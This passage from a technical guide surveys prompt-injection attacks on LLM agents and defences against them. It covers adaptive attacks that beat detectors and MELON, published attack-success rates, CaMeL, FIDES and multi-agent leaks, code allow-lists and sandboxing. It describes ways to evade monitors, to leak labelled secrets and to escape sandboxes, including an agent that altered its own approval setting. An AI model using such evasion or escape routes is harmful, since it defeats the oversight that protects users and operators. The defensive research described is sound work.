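In the main automated attack, a language model proposes several texts, the researchers run them against the defended system, and another model scores how close each came to the goal. The most promising texts become the starting point for the next round, up to 800 tries. The table shows results from AgentDojo, a simulated workplace where an assistant handles messages, travel bookings and calendars. The fixed attack is a standard text that comes with AgentDojo.

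| Model and defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Fixed attack succeeded | Adaptive attack succeeded | Median tries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no defence | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| with spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| with the request repeated | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| with PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| with Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| with Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
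| with PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| with MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, no defence | 57% | 35% | 100% | 14 |
| Meta SecAlign 70B | 73% | 5% | 96% | 37 |
| GPT-5 Mini, no defence | 72% | 0% | 75% | 58 |

The median covers only the cases where the attack eventually worked. StruQ isn't in the table because the team tested it separately, on its original task of resisting a command to print a certain word. The adaptive attack succeeded every time, often by imitating a message from the system's owner.

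GPT-5 Mini is the clearest example of how a fixed test can mislead. It scored perfectly against the standard attack text, but three quarters of the adaptive attacks on it succeeded. The spotlighting result is for a version that Nasr and colleagues describe as using delimiters, the form that Hines and colleagues advise against.

MELON's hidden test resembles noninterference. The test runs the model a second time on the same untrusted text but replaces the user's request with a request for a summary. If the model takes the same action both times, the text probably caused it. An attacker who knows this can write an instruction that applies only when the task isn't a summary. On Llama, such instructions raised the attack success rate from 76% to 95%.

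Detectors, like the guard model that checked the bookshop's reviews, can miss attacks that look like ordinary office notices, as many successful ones did. A detector strict enough to catch them would also block legitimate messages. The detectors Protect AI and PIGuard already cut the number of tasks Gemini completed roughly in half. *BASIS* (2026) proposes checking separately whether a text contains an injected instruction and whether the model would follow it, so that a system doesn't reject a document whose attack would have failed anyway.

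Nasr and colleagues also held a competition with $20,000 in prizes and more than 500 participants. The participants defeated every defence they faced, though most individual submissions failed. In a challenge that combined MELON with GPT-5, 1.1% or 2.4% of submissions succeeded, depending on how much reasoning the model did.

These experiments gave attackers plenty of computing power and feedback, including detectors' confidence scores. Someone who plants a comment on GitHub may never learn why the attack failed. So the results are evidence that the defences give no guarantee, but weaker evidence of how often they would fail in ordinary use.

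### Training against better attacks

Researchers have since begun to train and test models against adaptive attackers. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and Zhang (2026) train a model to consider whether an instruction it finds is relevant to the user's task, rather than whether it looks like a known attack. None of six adaptive attacks succeeded more than 10% of the time, and the average success rates on two models were 2.92% and 3.75%. However, the attackers had no access to the models' parameters, and the researchers chose the attacks themselves, so the defense still needs the kind of outside test that SecAlign failed.

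*SecOPD* (2026) uses a training goal close to noninterference. The model answers a request about a document that contains an attack, and a copy of the original model, which is given the clean document, scores every token of the answer. The trained model learns to write what it would have written without the attack. This brings its outputs with and without the attack closer together on the training examples and probably on similar texts, but does not guarantee the same for other texts.

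Other recent evidence favours protection outside the model. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) used an adaptive attacker to try to extract secrets from nine defended systems in more than 20,000 attacks. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in ordinary application code, which checked each answer before the user saw it, let no secret through in 15,000 attacks. However, a known secret is much easier to search for than a harmful line in a generated program.

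### The rates that developers publish

AI companies now publish success rates for attacks on their own models. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (24 July 2026) covers indirect prompt injection in coding, using tools and operating graphical interfaces. According to TechFeed, Anthropic developed the test with the security company Gray Swan and with British and American government institutes. It uses 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. A single attempt against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time.

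Other companies' models did worse on this test. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives attack success rates within 15 attempts of 16.5% for Muse Spark, 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 30.4% for GPT-5.6 Terra and 43.9% for GPT-5.6 Luna. OpenAI's own tests rank its three models in the opposite order. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that indirect attacks succeeded on average in 3.77% of cases with Sol, 3.32% with Terra and 2.94% with Luna. When Nakibly and Babo replayed attacks from GitHub, Luna did worse than Terra, which matches Anthropic's ranking of those two models.

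The type of task can matter even more than the model. VentureBeat, citing Anthropic's February 2026 system card, reported that none of 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface without additional safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and an attacker with 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. Safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%.

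The test behind the Opus 5 figures reuses a collection of attacks, so it can't measure how well an attack adapted to Opus 5 would work. It may also leave out the most effective route of attack, such as the instruction file that Forever Security used against Codex.

### A low rate and many attempts

Anthropic has also reported a 1% success rate against an adaptive attacker. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes that figure as a meaningful risk rather than a solved problem. A short calculation shows why. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in n attempts is:

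```
P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^n
1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63
```

If every attempt has the same 1% chance of success, whatever happened in the earlier ones, an attacker with 100 attempts would succeed at least once about 63% of the time. Published figures can test this assumption. The last column of the table shows the success rate that the formula predicts from the rate for a single attempt. The Opus 4.5 figures are from Gray Swan's test of very strong attacks, as reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

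| Model | Success in one attempt | Number of attempts | Measured success | Predicted if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63.0% | 99.2% |

The measured rates are all lower than the predictions, probably because some situations are much easier to attack than others. Suppose that attempts succeed 2% of the time in half of all situations and never in the rest. The average is still 1%, but at least one of 100 attempts succeeds in only about 43% of situations, because more attempts don't help where the chance is zero. The formula can also predict too low a rate, because an attacker who learns from each failure has a better chance on the fiftieth attempt than on the first.

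For an attacker to have less than a 1% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 independent attempts, the success rate per attempt would have to be below about 0.001%. A tester would have to see roughly 300,000 attacks fail in a row to be reasonably confident of such a rate, and the result would apply only to attacks like those tested. Parameterised queries don't depend on such an estimate, because the database handles parameter values as data and doesn't parse them as SQL.

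A lower attack success rate is still useful because attackers need more tries. In AgentDojo, the median number of tries was 14 for Llama 3.3 and 37 for Meta SecAlign, which was trained from the same model. More tries also give the operator more chances to notice the attack. Suppose each attempt has a 5% chance of alerting the operator, who then shuts the attacker out. An attacker who succeeds in 1% of attempts will get through before being caught about one time in six. If the success rate falls to 0.1%, this drops to about one time in fifty.

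This advantage depends on the operator seeing the attacker's failed attempts. An attacker who tests attacks on his own copy of the agent can fail hundreds of times in private and send the operator only one that worked.

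## Writing the program before reading the untrusted text

A parameterised query is safe from injection because the database fixes the query's structure before it receives the visitor's values. A developer can use the same order in a code-generating pipeline. One model writes the program from the trusted request alone. The untrusted text enters only when the program runs, as values in its variables, so it cannot change the program however it is worded.

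### Two models and a controller

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed such a design seven months after he named prompt injection. He wanted an assistant that could handle his email, but he assumed that any model that reads a stranger's message may obey it, so he split the work between two models. A privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools, for example to send email, but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, runs the tools and passes material between the two models.

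Suppose a user asks for a summary of her latest email. The privileged model outputs instructions for the controller to fetch the email, store it as $VAR1, and have the quarantined model summarise $VAR1. The controller puts the real email into the quarantined model's prompt and stores the summary as $VAR2. The privileged model then outputs an instruction to display $VAR2. It receives only the variable names, not the email or the summary, much as a programmer writes a SQL query with question marks in place of values he doesn't see.

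An instruction in the email can still corrupt the summary. In one of Willison's examples, the summary contains a request for the user to paste a scrambled string containing her private data into a web site in return for a funny picture. Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". He also worried about its complexity, because one mistake that passes the quarantined model's text to the privileged model removes the protection.

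He allowed one exception to the separation. If the quarantined model only has to choose from a fixed list of categories, the controller can check that the answer is on the list and then pass it to the privileged model.

### CaMeL

In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind identified a flaw in the original proposal and developed it into a working system called CaMeL. Willison (2025) explains the flaw with their example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and adds that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. The privileged model can plan every step without reading the notes. But the quarantined model has to find the address in them, and an instruction planted there can make it return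 the attacker's address instead. The assistant then follows the correct plan and sends the document to the attacker.

Parameterised queries have the same limit. They stop a visitor from changing the query, but not from entering another customer's account number. CaMeL therefore adds a check on the values.

The privileged model, which plans the task, writes the whole task as a program in a restricted version of Python. For Bob's document, the program might look like this:

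```
notes    = find_notes("last meeting with Bob")
address  = ask_quarantined("Bob's email address", notes, EmailAddress)
title    = ask_quarantined("Name of the document Bob wants", notes, Text)
document = fetch_document(title)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

The function `ask_quarantined` calls the quarantined model, which must answer in the stated format. CaMeL's own interpreter runs the program and labels every value. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes these labels as recording where a value came from and who may read it. When the program derives one value from another, the interpreter carries the labels over, so the label on `address` shows that it came from the notes.

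Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short Python function that checks the tool, its arguments and their labels, then allows or refuses the call. A policy for email might require that the recipient be known or be allowed to read the attachment. If the address is unfamiliar, the assistant can ask the user before sending anything. Because the policy is ordinary code, its result doesn't depend on how the attacker words an instruction.

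CaMeL's planning model reads no untrusted text, so the program it writes starts out untainted, and the interpreter can track each untrusted value through it. Taint tracking therefore works for this program, although it was useless for one written by a model that had read the complaints.

### The complaints chart again

In the original example, the manager's assistant copied a few rows of the complaints file, including the customer's sentence, into the context. Under the new design, the developer instead tells the model that the file has a column of dates called received and a column of text called message. The model can still write the same two lines of Python. The customer's sentence stays in the file while Python counts the dates.

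Suppose the manager also wants to know what the complaints are about. A model now has to read the messages, but it doesn't have to be the model that writes the program. The planning model could write this:

```
subjects = ["late", "damaged", "wrong item", "other"]
complaints = pandas.read_csv("complaints.csv", parse_dates=["received"])
complaints["subject"] = [classify(m, subjects) for m in complaints["message"]]
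month = complaints["received"].dt.to_period("M")
complaints.groupby([month, "subject"]).size().unstack().plot(kind="bar")
```

The function `classify`, which the developer wrote in advance, sends one message and the list of subjects to a quarantined model. If the reply is not exactly one of the four subjects, the function returns "other".

When the program reaches the hostile complaint, the quarantined model may well try to follow its instructions, but it has no tools, and the function discards any reply that isn't on the list of allowed replies. The customer can still get his late parcel counted as damaged goods, but he can't add a line to the program that sends the customer list, because the planning model finished the program without seeing his message. The planning model receives the same input whatever the customers write, so this step satisfies noninterference.

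The function sends each message separately because, in a batch, one complaint could contain an instruction to label every complaint in the batch as "other". *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* recommends the same separation for product reviews and job applications, where a writer may try to discredit competitors. A customer who wants to distort the chart further has to file more complaints, which would also distort it if a clerk sorted them.

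The developer also has to block a few other routes of attack. The column names must come from the firm, not from a file an outsider supplied. If the program fails, the error message may quote a complaint, so the planning model should receive only the error type. The program must also use the messages only as values and never join one into an SQL command.

### What the guarantee covers

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) call the first of CaMeL's two protections control-flow integrity. The system makes only the tool calls, in only the orders, that are possible under a plan based on the user's request and other trusted information. Untrusted values can decide which of the planned branches the program takes but can't add new ones.

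How much a stranger gains by choosing a branch depends on the program. A false label in the manager's chart moves one complaint from one bar to another. If the firm's program also paid a refund for every complaint labelled "damaged", the same false label would get the stranger a refund. The refund would be a planned action, so control-flow integrity would not prevent it. The developer would need a policy, such as a limit on the refund amount or a check against delivery records.

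The guarantee also assumes an honest user. The people who attacked MathGPT and the job-site chatbot typed their requests themselves, and CaMeL's planning model would have treated those requests as trusted instructions. A user who copies an attacker's text into their own request creates the same problem.

Protection against bad values depends on the quality of the policies. According to Willison, Debenedetti and colleagues say they have not solved prompt injection, partly because users have to write and maintain these policies. People who receive too many approval requests also tend to approve everything.

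### Fewer attacks and fewer completed tasks

Debenedetti and colleagues claim that CaMeL "effectively solves" AgentDojo, the simulated workplace that Nasr and colleagues later used for their adaptive attacks. Peters-Gill and colleagues give newer results from a version of AgentDojo in which one agent receives the request and delegates parts of it to others. They tested each model on 949 attacked tasks per arrangement, without any policies, so the figures measure the effect of control-flow integrity alone. The last column is for multi-CaMeL, an improved version of CaMeL that also controls how the agents communicate.

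| Model | Attacks succeeded without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent | With multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

CaMeL made a large difference to two older models. This test can't show any benefit for GPT-5.5, because none of the attacks worked on it even without CaMeL. CaMeL could still be useful for such a model, since adaptive attacks might still work, as they did on GPT-5 Mini. The better argument for CaMeL is that its guarantee doesn't depend on which attacks a tester has thought of.

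The team tested CaMeL on AssetOpsBench, a set of tasks about industrial equipment, such as finding the sensors that could reveal an overheating compressor. CaMeL lowered the share of tasks completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points. The drop was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, so models that are better at planning appear to lose less when they must plan before reading the untrusted text.

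Most of the failures occurred because the model had to commit to a program before it saw any data. Sometimes the result of one step showed that the task needed another step, which an ordinary agent would have added. In other cases, an agent couldn't find data for the requested period and returned data for a nearby one, and the program used the wrong figures. The researchers also had to document the exact format of every tool's output beforehand, because the planning model can't look at an example.

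Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) report in *The LLMbda Calculus* that switching on CaMeL's policy checks halved its performance on AgentDojo's banking tasks. A developer who wants protection against false addresses as well as false commands may therefore see many more tasks fail than they would expect from the AssetOpsBench figures.

### One agent's data becomes another agent's request

The few attacks that still succeeded with CaMeL in each agent all used the same gap. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrate it with three agents that run on GPT-5.2. A user asks the first agent to send Julie a summary of the job applicants. It gets the data from a database agent, has a quarantined model summarise it, and then calls a notification agent. The call looks roughly like this:

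```
notification_agent("Send Julie this summary: " + summary)
```

One of the database records contained an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The first two agents correctly handled it as data. But the notification agent takes whatever the first agent sends it as its user's request, so its planning model treated the summary as part of a trusted instruction. The model wrote a program that sent the summary to Julie and also emailed it to the attacker.

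The model that planned the first agent's work had joined a command and a value into one string, like the programmer of the vulnerable login page. The researchers' remedy resembles a parameterised query:

```
notification_agent("Send Julie the text in summary", variables={"summary": summary})
```

The notification agent's planning model receives only the sentence and the name of the variable. In multi-CaMeL, the interpreter enforces this by blocking any message between agents if the message depends on a tool's output. Variables keep their labels when they pass between agents, so policies still apply in the receiving agent. The extra restriction reduced the share of completed tasks by another 3.2 percentage points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models.

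Peters-Gill and colleagues also prove that in any hierarchy of two or more CaMeL agents that can pass results to each other freely, if one tool returns untrusted data, some user request will let that data influence another agent's plan.

### FIDES

CaMeL hides the output of every tool from its planning model, including output that nobody could have tampered with. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a more selective system from Microsoft. Its planning model chooses one action at a time, as an ordinary agent does, and is allowed to see tool results that are safe.

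FIDES labels each piece of data as trusted or untrusted and records who may read it. When an agent combines two pieces, the result keeps the restrictions of both. If Ann, Ben and Carl may read one document, and Ben, Carl and Dora may read another, then only Ben and Carl may read a summary of both. If either document is untrusted, so is the summary.

The planning model's context has a label too. When a tool returns something that would make the context less trusted or more secret, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model sees all other results in full. A policy can then require, for example, that the model choose a message's recipient while its context is trusted, but allow the message's text to come from a web page.

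FIDES can also track how much information a value could carry. The planning model can set a quarantined model's output to be a yes or no, a choice from a list, or free text, and FIDES adds this type to the label. A developer might let the agent act on a yes or no drawn from a stranger's email, but not on a sentence. Each yes or no gives the stranger one bit of influence, but ten of them can produce 1,024 combinations, so the developer still has to consider what the agent might do in each case.

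With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo. Without policy checks, every planner in the study, including FIDES, remained vulnerable to practical attacks. With the policies in force, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used OpenAI's o1. Without the checks, FIDES did 6.3% worse than the basic agent. Hiding data makes the work somewhat harder for the model, but it keeps the context trusted, so the policies block fewer legitimate actions.

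FIDES protects secrets less completely than noninterference would. It tracks where secret data goes, but not what an observer could infer from the agent's choice of actions. If an agent emails a supplier only when the firm's balance is low, the supplier could infer from an email that the balance is low. Costa and colleagues accept this limit because full noninterference would forbid almost any publicly visible action after the agent had read a secret.

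### Leaks in the labels

Garby and colleagues criticise CaMeL on similar grounds. It has no proof that its labels catch every flow of information, and they found cases that it misses. The following program, adapted from a classic example, reveals whether a secret bank balance exceeds 10,000:

```
poor = True
rich = True
if balance > 10000:
    poor = False
if poor:
    rich = False
if rich:
    send_email("outsider", "The balance is above 10,000")
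```

Suppose the balance is 12,000. The program sets `poor` to False, and CaMeL marks that variable as secret because the change depended on the balance. This makes the next condition false, so the program skips the line that would have changed `rich`. Because CaMeL marks only variables that the program changes, it still treats `rich` as public and allows the email. With a balance of 8,000, the program would have set `rich` to False and sent nothing.

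The leak requires such a program, and an attacker who can't reach the planning model has no obvious way to get one written. The example therefore weakens the claim to a guarantee more than it shows a practical attack. But multi-CaMeL uses the same interpreter, and Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that this gap could let untrusted data into a message to another agent.

Garby and colleagues also point to a risk in the loop that CaMeL uses to retry failed programs. Whether a policy blocks an attempt may depend on a secret, so an attacker who can cause repeated attempts and observe the outcomes could learn the secret one bit at a time. CaMeL's labels don't cover the loop because it runs outside the interpreter.

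Their alternative is a small programming language in which every value has a label. Their computer-checked proof establishes a form of noninterference for every program in the language, including agents that generate and run code. The proof ignores only what an observer could learn from whether a program finishes. On AgentDojo's banking suite, their agent completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did without policy checks, and it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. The language has a command that declares an untrusted value trustworthy, since real tasks sometimes require this. In both successful attacks, the model's plan had used this command on the attacker's data.

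Nikolaou and colleagues add a check before the program starts. Their system maps all the paths the program could take, and a standard verifier searches the map for violations of the developer's rules. A rule might forbid sending money if the recipient or the amount comes from an untrusted source. If the verifier finds a path that breaks a rule, the planning model receives a description of the path and tries again. The description can't contain untrusted text, because the program hasn't called any tools yet. The map simplifies loops, so the check may reject some safe programs.

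### Patterns for generated code

Not every application needs labels and its own interpreter. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* sets out six simpler or related designs. All six follow the principle that once a model has read untrusted text, that text must have no way to trigger an action with harmful side effects.

| Pattern | What it forbids | What hostile text can still affect |
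|---|---|---|
| Action selector | Any action the developer didn't prepare, and showing results to the model | The results, but not the choice of action |
| Plan-then-execute | New actions after the model has made its plan | The content of planned actions |
| Map-reduce | Reading several documents together, and passing on unchecked text | The result for its own document |
| Dual LLM | Showing untrusted text to the model that has tools | Values that the model handles by name |
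| Code-then-execute | Changes to the program once it has started | Values in the program, and the choice of branch |
| Context minimisation | Keeping the user's request after turning it into a query | The query |

An action selector can use SQL templates with placeholders for the model to fill in, which are ordinary parameterised queries. Context minimisation is the only one of the six aimed mainly at a hostile user. For example, a customer who tells a car dealer's chatbot to offer a huge discount can influence the search for current prices, but the system removes his request from the context before the model writes the reply.

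Fixing the list of commands in advance doesn't help much if the commands are powerful. In the paper's example, an assistant that organises files has committed to using only `find` and `mv`, the shell commands for finding and moving files. A planted instruction could still make it look for confidential files and move them to a public network drive. A plan for shell commands therefore has to restrict their arguments as well as their names.

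No model reads the stored rows in the paper's database assistant, so the assistant can't check whether a query's results answer the question.

### When the instructions are in the untrusted text

The main objection to all these designs is that some tasks can't be planned without the untrusted text. Costa and colleagues define the difference formally. Let solutions(d) be all the sequences of actions that complete a task correctly when the data the agent finds is d. The task is data-independent if at least one sequence works for all possible data:

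```
solutions(d1) ∩ solutions(d2) ∩ solutions(d3) ∩ ... ≠ ∅
```

Forwarding the three latest emails to a colleague is data-independent, because the agent takes the same steps whatever the emails contain. The steps for completing today's entries in a to-do list depend on the entries, since one may require a phone call and another a payment. The steps for fixing a bug described in a stranger's report also depend on the report, because different reports require different patches.

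One approach is to plan for many possibilities. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) tests this with agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. Such an agent normally examines the screen before every step. In the paper, a planning model instead writes a program in advance, with branches for the situations it expects, such as a cookie notice covering the page or a browser that is already open. At each point, a quarantined model looks at the screen and answers a question about it, and the program uses the answer to choose the next branch.

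The plans averaged 213 lines and about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and four branches for CaMeL's plans in AgentDojo. Roughly half of each plan went unused in each run. The strongest models kept at most 57% of their normal performance on OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks. Some smaller models improved by up to 19%, perhaps because the structured plans helped them.

More branches also give an attacker more paths to choose from. Foerster and colleagues built an advertisement that looked like a cookie notice. The quarantined model reported it as a cookie notice, the program followed its prepared branch for closing one, and the click led to the attacker's site. Comparing the screen with the page's underlying code, or using a second model as a check, makes such deception harder, but the team designed attacks against both defenses.

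*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) describes COBRA, which restricts the operations an agent may request from a website so that a wrong branch can do less damage. The paper leaves open how a planner that can't see the screen should recover from an unexpected situation.

Another approach is to show the planning model only a small, strictly formatted extract of the untrusted text. For coding agents, *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* suggests that a quarantined model convert outside documentation into a list of functions, with names of at most 30 characters. The agent then loses the documentation's explanations and examples, which are often the most useful part.

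A developer could treat the bug report the same way. The quarantined model would fill in a form, choosing the affected page from a list and recording the date the customer entered and whether the program crashed or gave a wrong answer. An agent given "booking page, 29 February, crash" could reproduce the fault and look for the cause in the project's own code. The reporter could lie about the date, but the form would have no field where he could suggest removing a security check. The form would fail for bugs its designers had not foreseen, and those are often the bugs for which a developer most needs the reporter's description.

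If the agent has to read the whole report, FIDES permits that too, but marks everything the agent does afterwards as untrusted. The agent could then write a patch, but a policy would stop it from publishing the patch or installing a package without a person's approval. That person has to find anything the report may have caused the agent to add. It could be as little as one line that imports the attacker's package, which the developer might then install himself when the program fails to compile.

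## Checking and confining generated code

A developer who can't keep untrusted text away from the model can still limit what the model's code does. A checking program can reject dangerous code before it runs, and the operating system can restrict what the code can access while it runs. Neither requires information about what the model read or whether anyone attacked it. David C advises designers to assume that the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can use.

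### Choosing a function instead of writing code

A developer can avoid running model-written code altogether by using an action selector, so that the model only chooses among prepared functions. For the complaints chart, the model's whole output might be this:

```
count_by(column="received", unit="month", chart="bar")
```

An ordinary program checks that the column, the unit and the chart type are on its lists of allowed values, then calls the function. A hostile complaint could still make the model choose the wrong column, but it couldn't make the assistant send the customer list, because the developer wrote no function that sends files.

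Rempe (2025), in the Cloud Security Alliance guide *LLMs Writing Code?*, recommends a similar division of labour even where the model writes code. The model should only make suggestions, while a trusted program around it checks identities, calls outside services and decides what may run.

Fixed functions limit the manager to the charts the developer foresaw. If she asks whether complaints rise after public holidays, and no function compares dates with a calendar, the assistant can't answer.

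### An allow-list for arithmetic

A maths site can't offer a function for every sum, so the model has to write expressions. The site can still refuse everything except arithmetic. This Python code does so for four operations:

```
import ast, operator

OPERATIONS = {ast.Add: operator.add, ast.Sub: operator.sub,
              ast.Mult: operator.mul, ast.Div: operator.truediv}

def evaluate(node):
    if isinstance(node, ast.Constant) and type(node.value) in (int, float):
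        return node.value
    if isinstance(node, ast.BinOp) and type(node.op) in OPERATIONS:
        return OPERATIONS[type(node.op)](evaluate(node.left), evaluate(node.right))
    raise ValueError("not allowed")

evaluate(ast.parse("12 * (3 + 4)", mode="eval").body)     # 84
```

`ast.parse` turns the text into a parse tree without running it. The function `evaluate` then goes through the tree, and at each node it returns a number, applies one of the four operations to two smaller results, or stops with an error. Code that tries to read the server's environment variables contains names, and `evaluate` stops with an error because it has no rule for them.

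The allow-list works for every possible input because the evaluator contains code only for arithmetic. It would have protected MathGPT's key however the visitor worded his request. The developer still has to limit the length of the text, since a huge expression can exhaust the parser. He also has to be careful about adding operations. If the list included powers, the seven characters `9**9**9` would make the evaluator compute a number with more than 369 million digits.

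Another developer might run full Python and reject any program that contains a forbidden word. Suppose, to keep the example harmless, that the forbidden word is `sqrt`, the name of the square-root function:

```
math.sqrt(9)
getattr(math, "sq" + "rt")(9)
```

Both lines return 3.0, but the forbidden word appears only in the first, because the second assembles the name while the program is running. The developer can also forbid `getattr`, but Python has other ways to reach the same function, and he has to think of all of them. The researchers who attacked PandasAI got past its list of forbidden terms with features like these.

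An allow-list works better for larger languages too, but it becomes harder to write. A developer who permits the pandas function `read_csv` so that programs can open the complaints file also permits network requests, because `read_csv` accepts a web address in place of a file name. A hostile program could put customer data in the address and so send it to whoever runs the site. The checker therefore has to examine each function's arguments as well as its name.

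No checker can determine for every possible Python program whether it will ever open a certain file. This follows from Rice's theorem (1953). A checker that lets no dangerous program through must therefore also reject some harmless ones.

### Searching code for known weaknesses

Static analysis examines code without running it and looks for patterns that often cause trouble. In Gadey and colleagues' log-file example, an analyser could follow the file name from the visitor's request to the line that opens the file and report that no recognised check lies between them. It would report this whether the model had made a mistake or copied a poisoned example.

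GitHub's Copilot cloud agent, which works on GitHub's servers and submits its changes as a pull request, checks its own code by default. According to GitHub, it runs the static analyser CodeQL, searches the code for passwords and keys, and looks up each new package in a database of known malware and serious vulnerabilities. It then tries to fix any problems it finds before finishing the pull request.

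These checks miss many problems. A package that an attacker registered yesterday won't be in the database yet, and the scanner used on the collection of Copilot code missed most of the weaknesses that people found. Static analysis is also poorly suited to detecting the program that sends the customer list, because many legitimate programs read a file and send it somewhere. Distinguishing this program from those would require knowing that the manager hadn't asked for the list to be sent.

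### What a sandbox separates

A sandbox restricts a program while it runs, so it also limits hostile code that the checks missed. Sandboxes differ mainly in how much the program still shares with the rest of the computer, especially whether it shares the kernel, the core of the operating system that opens files and network connections for every program.

| Boundary | What the generated program can use | What it shares with the computer |
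|---|---|---|
| Operating-system restrictions | The normal system, except for blocked files, connections and kernel functions | The kernel and all files that the rules leave open |
| Container | Its own set of files, processes and network connections | The kernel |
| Virtual machine | Its own operating system, with its own kernel, on simulated hardware | The software that simulates the hardware |
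| WebAssembly | Its own memory, and the functions that the surrounding program supplies | The program that runs it, and whatever those functions reach |

WebAssembly is a compact instruction format that browsers and some servers can run. A Python interpreter compiled to WebAssembly can run generated programs in the visitor's browser instead of on the server, where they could reach the operator's keys.

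*Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* (Haugland, 2026) explains why Cursor chose operating-system restrictions. On a Mac, containers would have allowed only Linux programs, while virtual machines started too slowly and used too much memory. Cursor instead uses Seatbelt, a macOS feature that applies a set of rules to a command and every program it starts. On Linux, Cursor combines Landlock, which restricts access to files, with seccomp, which blocks unsafe requests to the kernel.

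A server that runs programs for many strangers has more reason to accept the overhead of virtual machines. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* recommends them, with separate environments for users who must not share data. An attacker who took over one environment couldn't alter the application for later visitors. Docker sells a product that gives each coding agent its own small virtual machine.

Limits on file access and network access depend on each other. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) points out that an agent with free network access could send out the developer's login keys, while an agent with free file access could escape the sandbox and regain network access. One way to escape is to change a file that another program will run later. The editor Zed forbids its agent to write to the `.git` folder because Git runs scripts from that folder outside the sandbox. Claude Code's sandbox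 also blocks writes to its own settings files and the shell's startup files. A rule like this addresses the attack in which Copilot's agent changed its own approval setting.

Rempe also recommends limiting memory, processor use and running time (to 30 seconds, for example). These limits stop a program that never finishes, which may be harmful even if it opens no files.

### Blocked connections and keys kept outside

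The code that draws the complaints chart needs no network access, so the developer can switch that access off. A coding agent usually needs some access to download packages, so most makers of these agents allow connections only to certain domains.

Claude Code's sandbox restricts network access by requiring all connections to pass through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox. Anthropic explains that on Linux the sandboxed command has no other route to the network. The proxy checks each requested domain against a list of permitted domains. By default it doesn't decrypt the traffic, so it can't inspect the data being sent.

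The list's safety depends on which domains it permits. The default list in Cursor's *Terminal* includes github.com and several cloud storage services, where an attacker can also have an account. GitHub permits the package registries of popular programming languages, so an agent could install a malicious package from one of them. The package's code would then run under the same restrictions as the agent's other commands.

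When the firewall for Copilot's cloud agent blocks a connection, the agent records the address and the command in the pull request, which gives a reviewer a reason to look more closely. David C recommends watching for failed tool calls in general, because an attacker will probably need several tries.

A program can't steal a key that isn't in its environment. Codex's cloud version makes passwords and keys available while it prepares the project, then removes them before the agent starts, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. Claude Code can instead give a command a placeholder, which a proxy replaces with the real key when the command contacts a permitted site. If MathGPT had worked this way, the visitor who printed the environment variables would have received the placeholder.

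Hostile code can still use such a key without seeing it. If the key allows changes to all of a company's repositories, the placeholder does too. Anthropic's web version of Claude Code limits this access for Git by using a proxy that checks that the agent is pushing to the branch set for that session before it adds the real credentials.

Short-lived credentials limit how long a leaked key can be used. Someone used a key that still worked to publish the unauthorised version of Cline more than a week after the company had learned of the flaw. A key that expired after an hour would have been useless by then, though an attacker already inside the build server could have used it before it expired.

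*Agentic AI and Security* (2025), an article on Martin Fowler's website, adds that a container doesn't protect a password stored in the project. The agent needs the project, so the password is inside the container too. If the agent also reads untrusted web pages, it can leak the password.

### Dropping to the stranger's privileges

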